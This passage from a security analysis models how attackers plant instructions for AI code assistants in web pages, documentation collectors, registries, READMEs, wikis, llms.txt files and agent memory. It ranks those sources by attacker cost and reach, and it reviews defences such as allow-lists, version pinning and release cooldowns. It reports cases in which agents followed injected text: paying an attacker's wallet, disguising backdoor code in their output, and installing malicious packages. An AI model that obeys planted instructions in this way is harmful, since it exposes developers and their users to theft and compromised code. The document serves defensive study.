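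Codex seems to pass on more of the page's own wording. *Key Findings for Codex’s Web Search Behavior, GPT-interpreted*, an independent series of tests, found that Codex's web tool returns a window of numbered lines from the page. Text planted outside that window doesn't reach the model unless Codex also retrieves the part of the page that contains it.

For a web page, the probability $r$ that planted text reaches the model therefore depends on three steps:

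$$r = s \times o \times e$$

Here $s$ is the probability that the page appears in the results, $o$ is the probability that the assistant opens it if it appears, and $e$ is the probability that the planted text survives extraction once the page is opened. If $s$ is 0.1, $o$ is 0.5 and $e$ is 0.8, then $r$ is 0.04. An attacker who can get a developer to supply the page's address doesn't need the page to appear in the results.

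### Search and fetch settings in Claude Code and Codex

The Claude Code column describes the product in October 2026. The Codex column describes its defaults in June 2026.

| Setting | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Is search available by default? | Yes, but not through Amazon Bedrock | Yes, for local tasks |
| Are pages live or cached? | Live, with each response kept for 15 minutes | Cached, but live by default with full access to the machine |
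| Which domains need approval? | In the stricter modes, all except preapproved documentation sites and domains the user has allowed | Commands need approval to go online, but search has a separate setting |
| Does a separate model summarise the page? | Usually | The web tool returns extracted page text |

By default, Codex can search the web, but the commands it runs have no internet access. This makes it harder for a planted page to get Codex to steal data, because a command that tries to send out a password needs approval. A page request can also send data out, as Cursor's did in Simakov's tests with Jira tickets. Cached search should prevent this too, because it reads OpenAI's copy of the page and doesn't contact the attacker's server.

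Claude Code relies more on the developer's judgement. In Manual mode and in the mode that accepts file edits automatically, it asks before opening a page on an unfamiliar domain. The developer can approve one fetch or allow the domain permanently for that repository. Two less restrictive modes don't ask unless the developer has set a rule requiring approval for that domain.

The tool also checks whether each domain is safe before fetching from it, although a setting can turn this off. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), which examined the program as it ran, describes the check as a comparison with a deny-list of known bad domains. Such a list can't block a malicious site that nobody has reported yet.

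Permission for a domain covers every page on it, so a developer who permanently allows a large code-hosting site also allows whatever strangers publish there. Even a preapproved documentation domain could change hands if its owner let it lapse. Redirects to a different host are less of a problem because the tool reports the new address to Claude, which has to make a second request to open it, and that request goes through the same checks.

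Codex's "indexed" mode opens only addresses that OpenAI's servers have approved. Vaughan reports that users have to select this mode themselves and can't add their own addresses. The short extracts in live search results can still contain injected instructions, and the text at an approved address may change later.

OpenAI sets stricter rules for its own staff's use of Codex than for its customers'. *Running Codex safely* describes an internal policy that permits only cached search, requires approval before Codex contacts unfamiliar domains, and blocks Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text.

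### What it costs to get a page found

Publishing a page costs almost nothing, since many hosting services are free. Getting it to rank in search results costs more, and how much more depends mainly on how many good pages already answer the question.

In search results for card payments in Flask, an attacker's new page would compete with the payments company's documentation, old Stack Overflow answers and tutorials that other sites have linked to for years. Reaching the first few results could take months of work, and the attacker might never get there. Taking over a page that already ranks well would be faster, but the attacker would have to break into the site or buy its domain.

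A rare error message is much easier to target. There may be only a few relevant pages, so one that contains the exact message and a plausible fix could rank near the top as soon as the search service lists it. The same is true of a library released last week that nobody else has written about. In both cases the attack would reach few developers, because few will ask the question.

The functions that Gadey and colleagues planted likewise reached the model far more often for the tasks they were written for than for other tasks. Web search differs from retrieval from a stored collection because search services also consider a site's reputation and try to exclude spam, so a new site may not appear even if it closely matches the question.

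An attacker could try to make up for low reach by publishing pages about hundreds of rare errors. Each page would need little promotion, but a large batch of similar pages on a new site is easier for a search service to recognise as spam.

Criminals have already combined search manipulation with hidden instructions for AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two such campaigns, documented by security company Zscaler's research team, ThreatLabz. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search results, then hid the instructions from human visitors by either positioning text outside the visible page or putting it in metadata meant for machines.

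One campaign targeted code assistants. Its page imitated the documentation of a Python library and told any agent working on a coding task that it needed a $3 licence key to fix an error. The agent was supposed to send the payment for this worthless key to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The attacker also used the site to try to defraud human developers.

The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, under a similar domain name. The hidden text told agents to treat the fake site as the authority on DeBank and rank it first. Ranking manipulation can therefore target which pages the search service returns or which of those pages the assistant prefers.

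ThreatLabz ran its own agent against the sites with 26 language models. Four of them, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, made the fraudulent payment. Because ThreatLabz sent the agent to the sites, the test measured how models behave after they arrive ($g$), not how often a search would lead them there. The result is the share of models that paid, not the share of attempts that succeeded, so it can't be compared directly with the success rates in the earlier experiments.

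The low number is only partly reassuring for code assistants. Most of them have no wallet, and a request to pay a stranger should look suspicious because payment is an unusual way to fix a bug. But installing a package is an ordinary fix, and Tenet's fake error reports, which recommended a diagnostic tool, usually succeeded in controlled tests.

In the DeBank test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one, but no model was fooled when the researchers supplied the genuine site for comparison. An assistant that compares several pages may therefore resist a bad one if the others are good. For a rare error message or a new library, there may be no second page to compare, so the assistant has the least help with the questions that are easiest to target.

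Neither campaign shows how often real agents were deceived. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report which searches returned the sites, how high they ranked, or whether any agent outside the tests paid.

### Hidden instructions on live pages

In April 2026, Google published a much broader search for hidden instructions. Its researchers used Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages, mostly from the English-speaking web. They searched for phrases common in prompt injections, used Gemini to check whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page, and reviewed the results by hand.

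Most of the initial matches were harmless because they came from research papers, blog posts and articles about prompt injection. This complicates automatic filtering, especially for developers who work on security. A tutorial may have to quote an attack to explain it, so a filter that blocked every page containing a known injection would also block pages that teach people how to prevent attacks.

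The instructions that remained had various purposes:

- Some were pranks, such as telling an AI system to change its tone.
- Some asked AI summaries to include useful context.
- Businesses tried to make AI systems recommend them over competitors, in one case with text that an automated marketing tool seemed to have written.
- Site owners tried to keep AI systems away. One sent them to a page that never finished loading.
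- A small number tried to steal data.
- Several tried to delete the files on the user's machine.

The last group matters most for code assistants, because an assistant must be able to run commands to delete anything. Google considered the deletion attempts it examined unlikely to work, and thought most came from individuals experimenting or playing pranks. It found little sign of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

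The number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate it would roughly triple in a year, but Google gives no starting number, so the rise could represent dozens of pages or thousands. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots. A snapshot of 3 billion pages is 50% larger than one of 2 billion, and would likely contain more malicious instructions even if they had not become more common.

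Google didn't count instructions aimed at code assistants separately, so its scan can't show how common they are. The fake Python documentation that ThreatLabz found shows that they exist. Vaughan cites a May 2026 disclosure by the security company Cymulate that a crafted web page could make Codex on Windows run an attacker's program. The attack combined prompt injection with binary hijacking, which makes the system start the attacker's file instead of the intended program.

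The scan probably missed some attacks. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and any site that requires a login or asks crawlers not to visit. Searching for known phrases also misses unusual wording, and it can't find a flawed code example that contains no instruction. A low count of hidden instructions is therefore weak evidence that code on the web is safe to copy.

According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated attack campaigns. But Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains, which suggests that some attackers share tools and are no longer only experimenting. Unit 42 used its own monitoring data to classify the aims and methods of injections on web pages. It argues that defenders need to tell harmless instructions from malicious ones across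 the whole web, which was also the main difficulty in Google's scan.

### Pages a developer attaches by address

A developer can skip the search by giving the assistant the address of a page. The page doesn't have to rank, so $s$ no longer matters and $o$ is close to 1. The attacker has to get the address to the developer instead, perhaps through a forum post or a chat message. A colleague might also recommend a page without knowing that somebody has changed it.

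The assistants that Unit 42 examined in 2025 put attached material in a message marked as coming from the user, followed by a short assistant reply accepting it and then the developer's actual question. This layout may have made the attached text more persuasive, because a stranger's web page had the same label as the developer's own words and the assistant appeared to have already agreed to it.

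Unit 42's demonstration used a file of social media posts, not a web address. These assistants handled both through the same feature, so a web page with the same text would probably have had a similar effect, but Unit 42 didn't report testing one.

The planted post looked like an error message and contained instructions for the assistant to work the harmful code naturally into whatever it was writing. The assistant disguised the code as a function that fetched extra data for the analysis. The attacker didn't need to know which programming language the developer used, because the assistant could adapt the code. An attacker who plants a flawed example, by contrast, has to guess the task and usually the language.

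Unit 42 advises developers to examine anything they attach and to read the code before running it. For web pages, reading the code is the more reliable precaution, because a developer viewing a page in a browser won't see hidden text. It might have exposed the backdoor, although Unit 42 expects many users to apply the code first and check only whether the output is right.

These findings may not apply to every current product. For example, Claude Code's extraction step might drop the injected text. But a developer who needs the complete page can ask Claude to download it with an ordinary command, as Anthropic suggests, and this skips the extraction step.

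### Pages that change and copies that don't

The owner of a web page can change it at any time because the web, unlike a package registry, has no rule that keeps published text fixed. A developer who reads a tutorial in the morning and asks an assistant to follow it in the afternoon can't be sure the assistant will get the same text.

A site can also send different text to different visitors at the same moment. Claude Code's fetching tool identifies itself to each site it visits and requests Markdown if the site offers it. Sites use this to send a cleaner copy of the page, but a dishonest one could send the assistant planted text while showing a harmless page to anyone who opened the address in a browser. A developer investigating this would need the text the tool downloaded, but the conversation usually contains only the answer extracted from it.

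A cache makes this kind of targeting harder, because the site receives no request when a particular developer's assistant retrieves the page. The site can still send OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects pages, different content from what people see.

It is safer to assume that a planted page can enter OpenAI's search cache like any other page, since OpenAI advises users not to trust cached results. Vaughan, however, rates the risk of cached search as minimal, arguing that OpenAI has screened and cleaned the content in advance.

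A cache also changes how long planted text lasts. Suppose an attacker controls a documentation page for $d$ hours, and a crawler copies the page every $T$ hours, at times the attacker can't predict. If $d$ is shorter than $T$, the chance that the crawler copies the planted text is $d/T$. Once copied, the text stays in the cache for $T$ hours, so the expected time for which assistants can retrieve it is

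$$\frac{d}{T} \times T = d$$

If an attack lasts one hour and a crawler visits every ten days, there is a 1 in 240 chance that the crawler will pick up the planted text, which the cache will then serve for 240 hours. On average, the planted text is served for one hour, the same as on a live page. A cache therefore makes a short attack unlikely to reach anyone, but makes it last much longer when it does. An attacker who knew when the crawler would visit could time the attack to be cached, as Carlini and colleagues found with snapshots of Wikipedia.

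The actual interval is uncertain. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a similar cached mode in ChatGPT and says that freshness varies by site, page, language, region and content type.

The cache is least useful for new subjects. If a library changed yesterday, OpenAI's index may still have only the old documentation. ChatGPT users who need a page outside the index have to supply the text themselves or switch to live search, if their workspace allows it. Codex users can also choose live search. Developers therefore have the most reason to look outside the cache when they are working with something new, which is also when an attacker's page competes with the fewest other pages.

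Planted text can outlast both the page and the cache if the assistant saves it to memory. Codex has an optional memory feature, off by default, that carries information from past sessions into new ones. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, a session that used web search can contribute to these memories unless the user changes a separate setting. By default, a memory remains eligible for Codex's periodic consolidation until it has gone unused for 30 days, and users can extend this limit to a year. If Codex has saved a false fix for the checkout error, it might suggest the same fix weeks later without searching the web again, even if the page has been deleted and the cache updated.

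## The sources compared by cost, persistence and reach

Most planted text starts in one kind of source, even if an assistant later copies it somewhere else. The table below compares the six kinds. A dagger (†) marks a cell that rests on judgement, either because nobody has measured it or because it generalises from one or two cases. In the last column, "seen in attacks" means that attackers have used the source, whether or not a code assistant followed what they planted.

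| Source | Who can write | Lowest known cost | What checks the text | How long it lasts | Reach | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public documentation and collectors | Maintainers; anyone through a pull request or their own library entry | A free account | A maintainer's review at Context Hub; filtering of rules at Context7 | Until someone corrects it, then up to about 45 days in Context7 (ten more for websites) | Developers who ask about that product† | Demonstrated; one attacker exploited an error in official documentation |
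| Package registries | Anyone for a new package; maintainers for an existing one | A free account | Name rules and malware reports, but no approval of descriptions | Median of 3.1 hours in well-known takeovers; over three years for one obscure package | People who install the package or find its page† | Seen in attacks |
| Question-and-answer sites | Anyone | A free account | Votes, review queues and spam flags | Possibly years† | People who ask a similar question† | Seen in attacks on people; demonstrated on assistants |
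| Open-source repositories | Anyone for issues and their own repositories; maintainers for code | A free account | Usually nothing for issues; a maintainer's review for code | Five minutes for the Cline issue; possibly years in a fork† | Contributors, or all users if the attacker reaches a release† | Seen in attacks |
| Internal wikis, tickets and chat | Employees; anyone through a support form or error report | One email | Usually nothing for tickets†; colleagues and the edit history for the wiki† | Possibly years† | One organisation for each planted copy | Demonstrated for tickets and error reports; only argued for wiki pages |
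| Web pages | Anyone | Free hosting, though ranking may take months of work† | Search ranking and spam filters | As long as the owner keeps the page, plus any time in a cache | Anyone whose search finds the page† | Seen in attacks |

The cost column shows little difference between the sources, because a free account, an email or a free web page is enough to get text into some part of each one. The larger costs are in getting the text past a reviewer or making it rank well enough for an assistant to retrieve it. Nobody has estimated either cost for code assistants.

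A maintainer's review may also be a weaker check than the table suggests. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports an experiment in which 15 people each read three README files and flagged anything unusual. The researchers had planted instructions to send local files to an outside server. None of the readers identified them, and 40% of the reviews commented only on grammar or wording. Maintainers who know their own project might do better. Context Hub's maintainers may have had no automated help, since SC Media reports that Shmueli found no sign of scanning for instructions or package names in the public repository.

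### An estimate of affected answers

The number of answers that a planted text affects is roughly

$$A = d \times n \times r \times g$$

Here $d$ is the number of days the text is live and $n$ is the number of relevant requests a day. As before, $r$ is the probability that the text reaches the model and $g$ is the probability that the model then follows it.

Suppose $r$ is 0.5 and $g$ is 0.44. The value of $g$ is close to the rate Shmueli measured for Sonnet, which wrote the fake dependency in 35 of 80 runs. The value of $r$ is a guess, as are the days and requests in both examples.

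A planted documentation entry that stays live for 5 days and receives 200 relevant requests a day would affect about 220 answers:

$$5 \times 200 \times 0.5 \times 0.44 = 220$$

A false page in a company wiki might receive only 5 relevant requests a day but last a year. It would affect about 400:

$$365 \times 5 \times 0.5 \times 0.44 \approx 400$$

Both examples use the same $r$ and $g$, so their order depends only on total requests, which are 1,000 for the documentation entry and 1,825 for the wiki page. A modest change to any one of the assumptions below would put the documentation entry first.

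| Assumption | Value in the example | Documentation comes first if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Days the documentation entry is live | 5 | More than 9.1 |
| Requests a day for the documentation entry | 200 | More than 365 |
| Days the wiki page is live | 365 | Less than 200 |
| Requests a day for the wiki page | 5 | Less than 2.7 |
| $r$ for the documentation entry alone | 0.5 | More than 0.91 |

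The lifetimes are the least certain of these figures. Context7 can go 45 days without refreshing a less popular library, so an entry there could easily last longer than nine days, though such a library may not get 200 requests a day. Documentation for the most popular libraries becomes stale after one day. High traffic and long life therefore don't usually occur together in Context7, and an estimate that uses the highest plausible value for both will be too high. Nobody has measured how long a false wiki page survives. If a company found the page within six months, it would fall below the documentation entry in this comparison.

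The estimate counts answers, not people. If the wiki belongs to a company with twelve developers, the 400 answers go to at most twelve people, while the 220 answers could go to 220 developers at different companies. The estimate also treats every answer as equally harmful. The issue title that probably led to the Cline release needed to influence only one agent, and about 4,000 downloads followed. The formula is more useful for a flawed example that does a little damage each time someone copies it.

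### How the source changes r and g

Using one $r$ and one $g$ for both examples keeps the arithmetic simple, but both probabilities depend on the source.

An assistant may choose one search result over another because of the site it comes from. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search for products, hotels and academic papers. They compared pairs of results in which one met one more of the user's requirements than the other, and counted the cases in which the model selected only one. When the worse result came from a site the model generally preferred and the better one from a site it generally avoided, the model selected the worse result 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, it selected the worse result 2% of the time. Both figures are medians across models and subjects.

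A site's name itself affected which items the models chose. To separate this effect from differences in the quality of the sites' descriptions, Song and colleagues kept each item's title and content the same and changed only the site it appeared to come from. In every model and all three subjects, items were more likely to be chosen under a preferred site's name.

They did not test code. If code assistants behave similarly, the same planted sentence could have a higher $r$ on a site the model prefers than on an unfamiliar blog, even if both pages rank equally well. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) also found consistent preferences between sources, generally stronger in larger models, but concluded that predicting them in practice requires tests under realistic conditions, so it is hard to say which sites would benefit.

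The value of $g$ depends on what the source lets an attacker write. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) edited only the files that explain how to set up a project, such as the README and the list of required packages. Coding agents reliably caught obvious misspellings of package names, but they were more likely to accept a plausible variation in punctuation, and nearly all of them missed a change to the registry that the packages came from. An attacker who can edit setup files can make that registry change, while one who can only name a new package on its registry page has fewer options.

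The attack's success also depends on where the instruction is placed. In the README experiment, the attack succeeded in about 91% of tests when the instruction was on a page two links away from the README, compared with about 84% for direct commands in general. If that page belonged to another site, the README row of any table would not cover it.

There is also a problem with taking $g$ from one experiment and $r$ from another. In Shmueli's test every agent received the planted guide, whereas in ordinary use an assistant mostly retrieves planted text for the requests it fits best. The model may also be more likely to follow it for those requests. Suppose half of the 1,000 documentation requests fit the text closely and half fit it badly:

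| Requests | $r$ | $g$ | Affected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 that fit closely | 0.9 | 0.8 | 360 |
| 500 that fit badly | 0.1 | 0.08 | 4 |
| Simple average | 0.5 | 0.44 | 220 by the formula, 364 in fact |

The averages are the same as in the first example, but the text affects 364 answers instead of 220. The experiment by Gadey and colleagues suggests a similar pattern. For tasks the attacker had not anticipated, the model received planted functions far less often, and when it did receive them, it copied them somewhat less often. Those cases are too few to show how much $g$ falls.

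### Rankings for three attackers

The estimate covers only what happens once the text is live, but getting it there is easy for some attackers and impossible for others. The following ranking is a judgement of how much harm an attacker could expect to do through each source for a given effort.

| Position | Outsider with a free account | Someone holding a maintainer's account | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
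| 1 | Repositories, through issues | Package registries | Internal sources, through the wiki |
| 2 | Internal sources, through tickets and error reports | Public documentation | Repositories, through the company's instruction files |
| 3 | Web pages | Repositories | Public documentation, if the company publishes any |
| 4 | Public documentation | Internal sources, through tickets and error reports | Web pages |
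| 5 | Package registries | Web pages | Package registries |
| 6 | Question-and-answer sites | Question-and-answer sites | Question-and-answer sites |

The best sources for an outside attacker are those where nobody has to approve the text and an agent is certain to read it. Issues, support tickets and error reports can all meet both conditions. They work only against projects or companies whose agents handle such text, but the attacker can send the same message to hundreds of these targets. Publishing a web page about a rare error takes nearly as little effort, but few people will search for that error. Public documentation is a worse option because the attacker needs a maintainer's approval or has to attract developers to a new library entry.

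Package registries rank low in the outsider's column, despite all the malware criminals publish there, because a new package needs an audience. The malicious packages that *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found on PyPI had few downloads on average. An outsider usually gets more from a package by recommending it somewhere else, as the Raydium attacker did on Stack Exchange. That answer led readers to the malicious package, so ranking the two sources separately understates what they can do together.

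Someone with a maintainer's account can reach a package's existing users quickly because many projects install the newest release automatically. The malicious versions of litellm spread widely within hours this way. But malware in a popular package also attracts attention quickly, so an attacker who wants to remain unnoticed might prefer to change a recommended setting in the documentation, where a malware scanner would find nothing. Editing the repository's instruction file comes third because it reaches contributors but not everyone who uses the library.

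An insider can edit the wiki under their own name and may know which pages colleagues' assistants retrieve. They can also better predict what developers will ask. Lin and colleagues suggest that an attacker could learn this by reading public project requirements, following code reviews or intercepting a team's messages. An employee can usually read all of these without intercepting anything. This knowledge greatly reduces the number of examples an attacker has to plant. The company's instruction files have a higher $r$ than most wiki pages, but colleagues normally review changes to them.

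The two examples from the estimate show why one ranking can't serve all three attackers. Assume that maintainers accept one in ten documentation entries from strangers, and that the insider has no special access to public documentation. Multiplying each estimate by the chance of getting the text in gives the expected number of affected answers:

| Attacker | Documentation entry | Wiki page |
|---|---|---|
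| Outsider with a free account | 22 | 0 |
| Someone holding a maintainer's account | 220 | 0 |
| Insider | 22 | About 400 |

The wiki page is useless to two of the attackers but the best choice for the third, so an average of the rows would describe none of them. The attackers also have different aims. An employee with a grudge may care only about one company and gain nothing from reaching thousands of strangers.

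### What happens to one README sentence

The comparison table lists each source in its own row, but text often moves between sources. Suppose an attacker gets the maintainer of a payments library to accept a README sentence that advises developers to install a second package, which the attacker owns.

Context7 copies the sentence the next time it refreshes the library. A search service also finds the sentence, so an assistant searching for a way to take payments can retrieve it there. The developer of the Flask shop then asks an agent to add card payments. The agent retrieves the sentence from Context7 or the search service, installs the package and records it in the shop's CLAUDE.md as a required dependency.

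That last copy turns advice from a library's authors into a standing rule of the shop's own project, because the instruction file loads automatically, while an agent reads a README when it needs to. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a way to restrict what coding agents can do, still classes the two files as equally untrusted.

A month later the maintainers notice the sentence. What remains depends on whether they delete only the sentence or remove the whole repository.

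| Copy | If they delete the sentence | If they delete the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Context7 | Disappears after the next refresh, though the developer whose request starts it still gets the old text | Remains, because Context7 keeps serving the last version it indexed |
| Live search and fetch | Disappears from newly fetched pages once any 15-minute copy expires | The page can no longer be fetched after that time |
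| Cached search | Remains until the search service updates its index | Remains until the search service updates its index |
| The shop's CLAUDE.md | Remains until someone edits the file | Remains until someone edits the file |

Only the copy in CLAUDE.md survives in every case. Nothing connects it to the README, so no refresh will correct it, and the library's maintainers don't know it exists. Deleting the repository is worse for Context7 users than deleting the sentence, because it leaves Context7 without a corrected version to copy.

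It is uncertain how often an agent would write the sentence into CLAUDE.md. All three models in Shmueli's test altered the file in some runs, but the planted guides contained explicit instructions to do so. An ordinary recommendation in a README would probably be added to the file less often.

Agents write a lot of project documentation. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examined 557 real coding sessions and found 3,033 occasions on which an agent searched for, read or wrote documentation. Instruction files accounted for 35.4% of these, the agents' own working notes for 25.1%, and API references for only 1.3%. Agents created or edited documentation 87 times for every 100 times they consulted it, so text that one agent reads has many opportunities to end up in documentation that a later agent will read.

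These figures cover files in the project and a few calls to documentation tools. Gao and Chen could not see pages that agents read on the web, so the 1.3% doesn't show that public documentation is unimportant. They also counted an instruction file only when the agent opened or changed it during the session, so 35.4% is an underestimate of how often agents receive these files. Agents in these sessions were less likely to run tests soon after consulting documentation, even after Gao and Chen controlled for the stage of the work. A test might not reveal a malicious package anyway, but this finding gives no reason to expect that agents routinely check what they have read.

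A planted sentence can spread further through an assistant's memory. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco describes MemoryTrap, a method of planting text in the memory of Anthropic's Claude Code that no longer works. One poisoned entry could spread across sessions, users and subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for part of a task. Habler uses "trust laundering" to mean mixing untrusted text with trusted text until the two are hard to tell apart.

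### Trusted pages that name unclaimed packages

An attacker can sometimes gain the reach of official documentation without writing any of it. Many companies publish llms.txt files, which describe a website's contents for AI agents. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers checked 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies. On 120 sites, the files named packages or domains that nobody had registered. Possible causes include copying errors, renamed packages and documentation made up by an AI system.

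The researchers registered some of the package names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when installed. The first contact came from a Fortune 500 company in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Schneier, in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, adds that the packages recorded which programs had started each installation, and that these records showed Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes were involved.

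According to Xakep's Russian-language report *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026), the llms.txt file on the website of Clerk, a login service, contained a command that named a package that had been missing from npm. An attacker had already registered the name and published malware under it. Clerk corrected the file after the researchers warned it. The company said that the command was safe if the agent had installed the matching program from Clerk's own plugin, but that other agents could have installed the malware.

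This attack combines the cost listed in the registry row with the reach listed in the documentation row. The attacker needed only an npm account, while Clerk supplied the trusted page. Clerk's correction didn't remove the malicious package, so an older copy of the file in a collector or search cache could still have sent an agent to the package.

The wrong name can start with an AI system and then spread through people's repositories. In 2024, Slashdot's *AI Hallucinated a Dependency* reported that several large businesses, including Alibaba, had published source code that included a package an AI system had invented. A researcher had registered the name with a harmless package, which developers then downloaded thousands of times. No attacker had planted anything in those companies' repositories, but an attacker who registered the name first could have exploited them.

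Once text has moved this way, investigators may be unable to find where it started. On 22 October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder that told a coding agent to install a known malicious npm package. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) says the company stopped the agent before any code ran but could not determine how the file had reached the machine. Deleting the file protected that folder, but the customer still didn't know whether the unidentified source held another copy.

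## Controls on the assistant's side

A company can't check every page, package and ticket that its assistants might read. But it can limit which ones they use and how soon, and it can clean up the copies when something goes wrong. When they work as intended, the main controls have these effects:

| Control | Attacker cost | Persistence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list of sources | Higher if strangers can't write to the listed sources | No change | Narrower |
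| Fixed versions | No change | Longer if the fixed version is already bad | Narrower for text added later |
| Waiting period | Higher, because the text has to escape notice for longer | No change | Narrower if someone finds the text in time |
| Record of origin | Higher if the assistant filters by author | Shorter if someone uses the record to find copies | Narrower if the assistant filters by author |
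| Deletion from copies | No change | Shorter | No change |
| Limits on permissions | No change | No change | No change, but injected instructions do less damage |

### Allow-lists of sources

An allow-list names the sources an assistant may use and blocks everything else. The Flask shop might list the payments company's documentation, Flask's own site and PyPI. A stranger's new website would then have no effect, however well it ranked, and an attacker would have to get text into one of the listed sources.

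npm recently made allow-lists part of its default settings. Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*, reports that npm 12, released on 8 July 2026, refuses packages from Git repositories and web addresses unless a developer permits them. It also runs a package's installation scripts only if the project has approved them, a change that GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) had announced in June. The hijacked release of Cline used such a script to install OpenClaw, so this default would probably have stopped it on machines that hadn't approved Cline's scripts. A malicious package can still do harm without a script, because its code runs when the developer starts the program.

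npm's limits on where packages come from are blunt. According to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), each one accepts only "all" or "none", so a team that needs one package from a Git repository has to permit them all. Lists of websites cost developers most when they need help with a rare error or a new library, because the only answer may be on an unlisted site. If they keep adding sites to get their work done, the list gradually stops restricting anything.

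A site on the allow-list may also let anyone post text. Invariant Labs describes a user who has a public and a private repository on GitHub and connects an agent to the account. A stranger can plant an instruction for the agent in an issue on the public repository. An allow-list that includes GitHub admits the issue, and so does one that includes only the user's own repositories. The list would have to filter by author as well as by site to keep the issue out.

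### Fixed versions

A project that "pins" a dependency installs one exact version until someone changes it. A company can do the same with documentation by saving a reviewed copy that matches the software version it uses, so text that an attacker plants later doesn't reach the assistant.

Pinning packages is less effective than it sounds because a project usually pins only its direct dependencies, the packages it names itself. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, simulated a year of updates to npm projects. About a quarter of the GitHub repositories in their sample had at least 498 direct and indirect dependencies. For projects of that size, pinning the direct dependencies did not reduce exposure to malicious updates and could increase it. The indirect dependencies still update, and pinning can create conflicts that npm resolves by installing extra copies of a package.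 A lock file records the exact version of every dependency, which solves this for a finished application until someone regenerates the file. But a library can't pass its lock file on to the projects that use it.

Pinned versions also keep their old flaws. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long projects in Maven, a package system for Java, took to adopt a security fix. Among those that adopted the fix after the flaw became public, half took more than 88 days. The figure excludes projects that never updated.

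Code assistants make this worse by choosing old package versions themselves. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two agents 60 tasks that called for common packages. Among runs that used the expected package, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%, mostly when they relied on memory instead of looking the version up. An outdated version isn't necessarily unsafe, and the agents sometimes chose one deliberately for compatibility. But *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) found known vulnerabilities in 2.5% of the versions that agents selected, compared with 1.6% for people. The agents' vulnerable versions were also harder to fix, since 37% needed a major upgrade, compared with 13% of people's.

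Sharma and colleagues built a tool, also called YUL, that checks each dependency an agent is about to add and rejects any version that isn't the latest. In more than nine out of ten runs where agents first chose an older version, they ended on the latest release with YUL. Requiring the latest version protects a project from old flaws but exposes it to new malicious releases. According to Datadog Security Labs, the malicious axios versions were discovered roughly three hours after their release. If an agent had tried to pin a safe older version during those hours, YUL would presumably have directed it to the malicious one.

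### Waiting periods

With a waiting period, the package manager ignores any release younger than, say, seven days, so that others have time to find malware in it. The wait applies to each release separately. The Raydium attacker uploaded a harmless version eight days before the malicious ones, but a seven-day wait would still have blocked the malicious versions for their first week.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) traces dependency cooldowns to 2019, when the update bot Renovate introduced a delay because npm lets owners withdraw a package soon after publishing it. More recent cooldowns are intended for security. Willison (2026) lists seven package managers that added or extended a minimum-age setting between September 2025 and February 2026, and *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo*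 (Gooding, 2026) reports that Rust's package manager will get an optional cooldown.

JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours* lists a default wait of one day for pnpm 11, an alternative to npm, while npm has no wait until a developer sets one. Santos-Grueiro notes that pnpm's default allows a newer release if no older one fits the request. A malicious package first published an hour ago has no older releases, so an agent that follows a planted recommendation could still install it. Since version 11.1.3, pnpm enforces the wait strictly if a developer sets it explicitly.

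#### How many attacks a delay would have stopped

Santos-Grueiro calculates that a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases in the takeovers he reconstructed, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. In a smaller count, quoted in insanitybit's *On dependency cooldowns* (2025), William Woodruff found that eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week.

An informal survey by daniakash, in *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, is less favourable. A seven-day wait would probably have blocked 11 attacks and shortened the exposure in two more, but it would have done little about long ones such as SolarWinds, which lasted about nine months. The difference comes largely from the choice of attacks, since Santos-Grueiro counted only releases published with stolen credentials, which people tend to catch quickly. The counts also share some famous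 attacks, so they don't confirm one another as strongly as separate samples would.

Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Kansas, used a broader source, the detection times of npm malware in GitHub's advisory database, and recommends waiting eight days. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* recommends three for Dependabot, GitHub's bot for proposing updates, because most of these attacks end sooner and a longer wait would delay useful updates.

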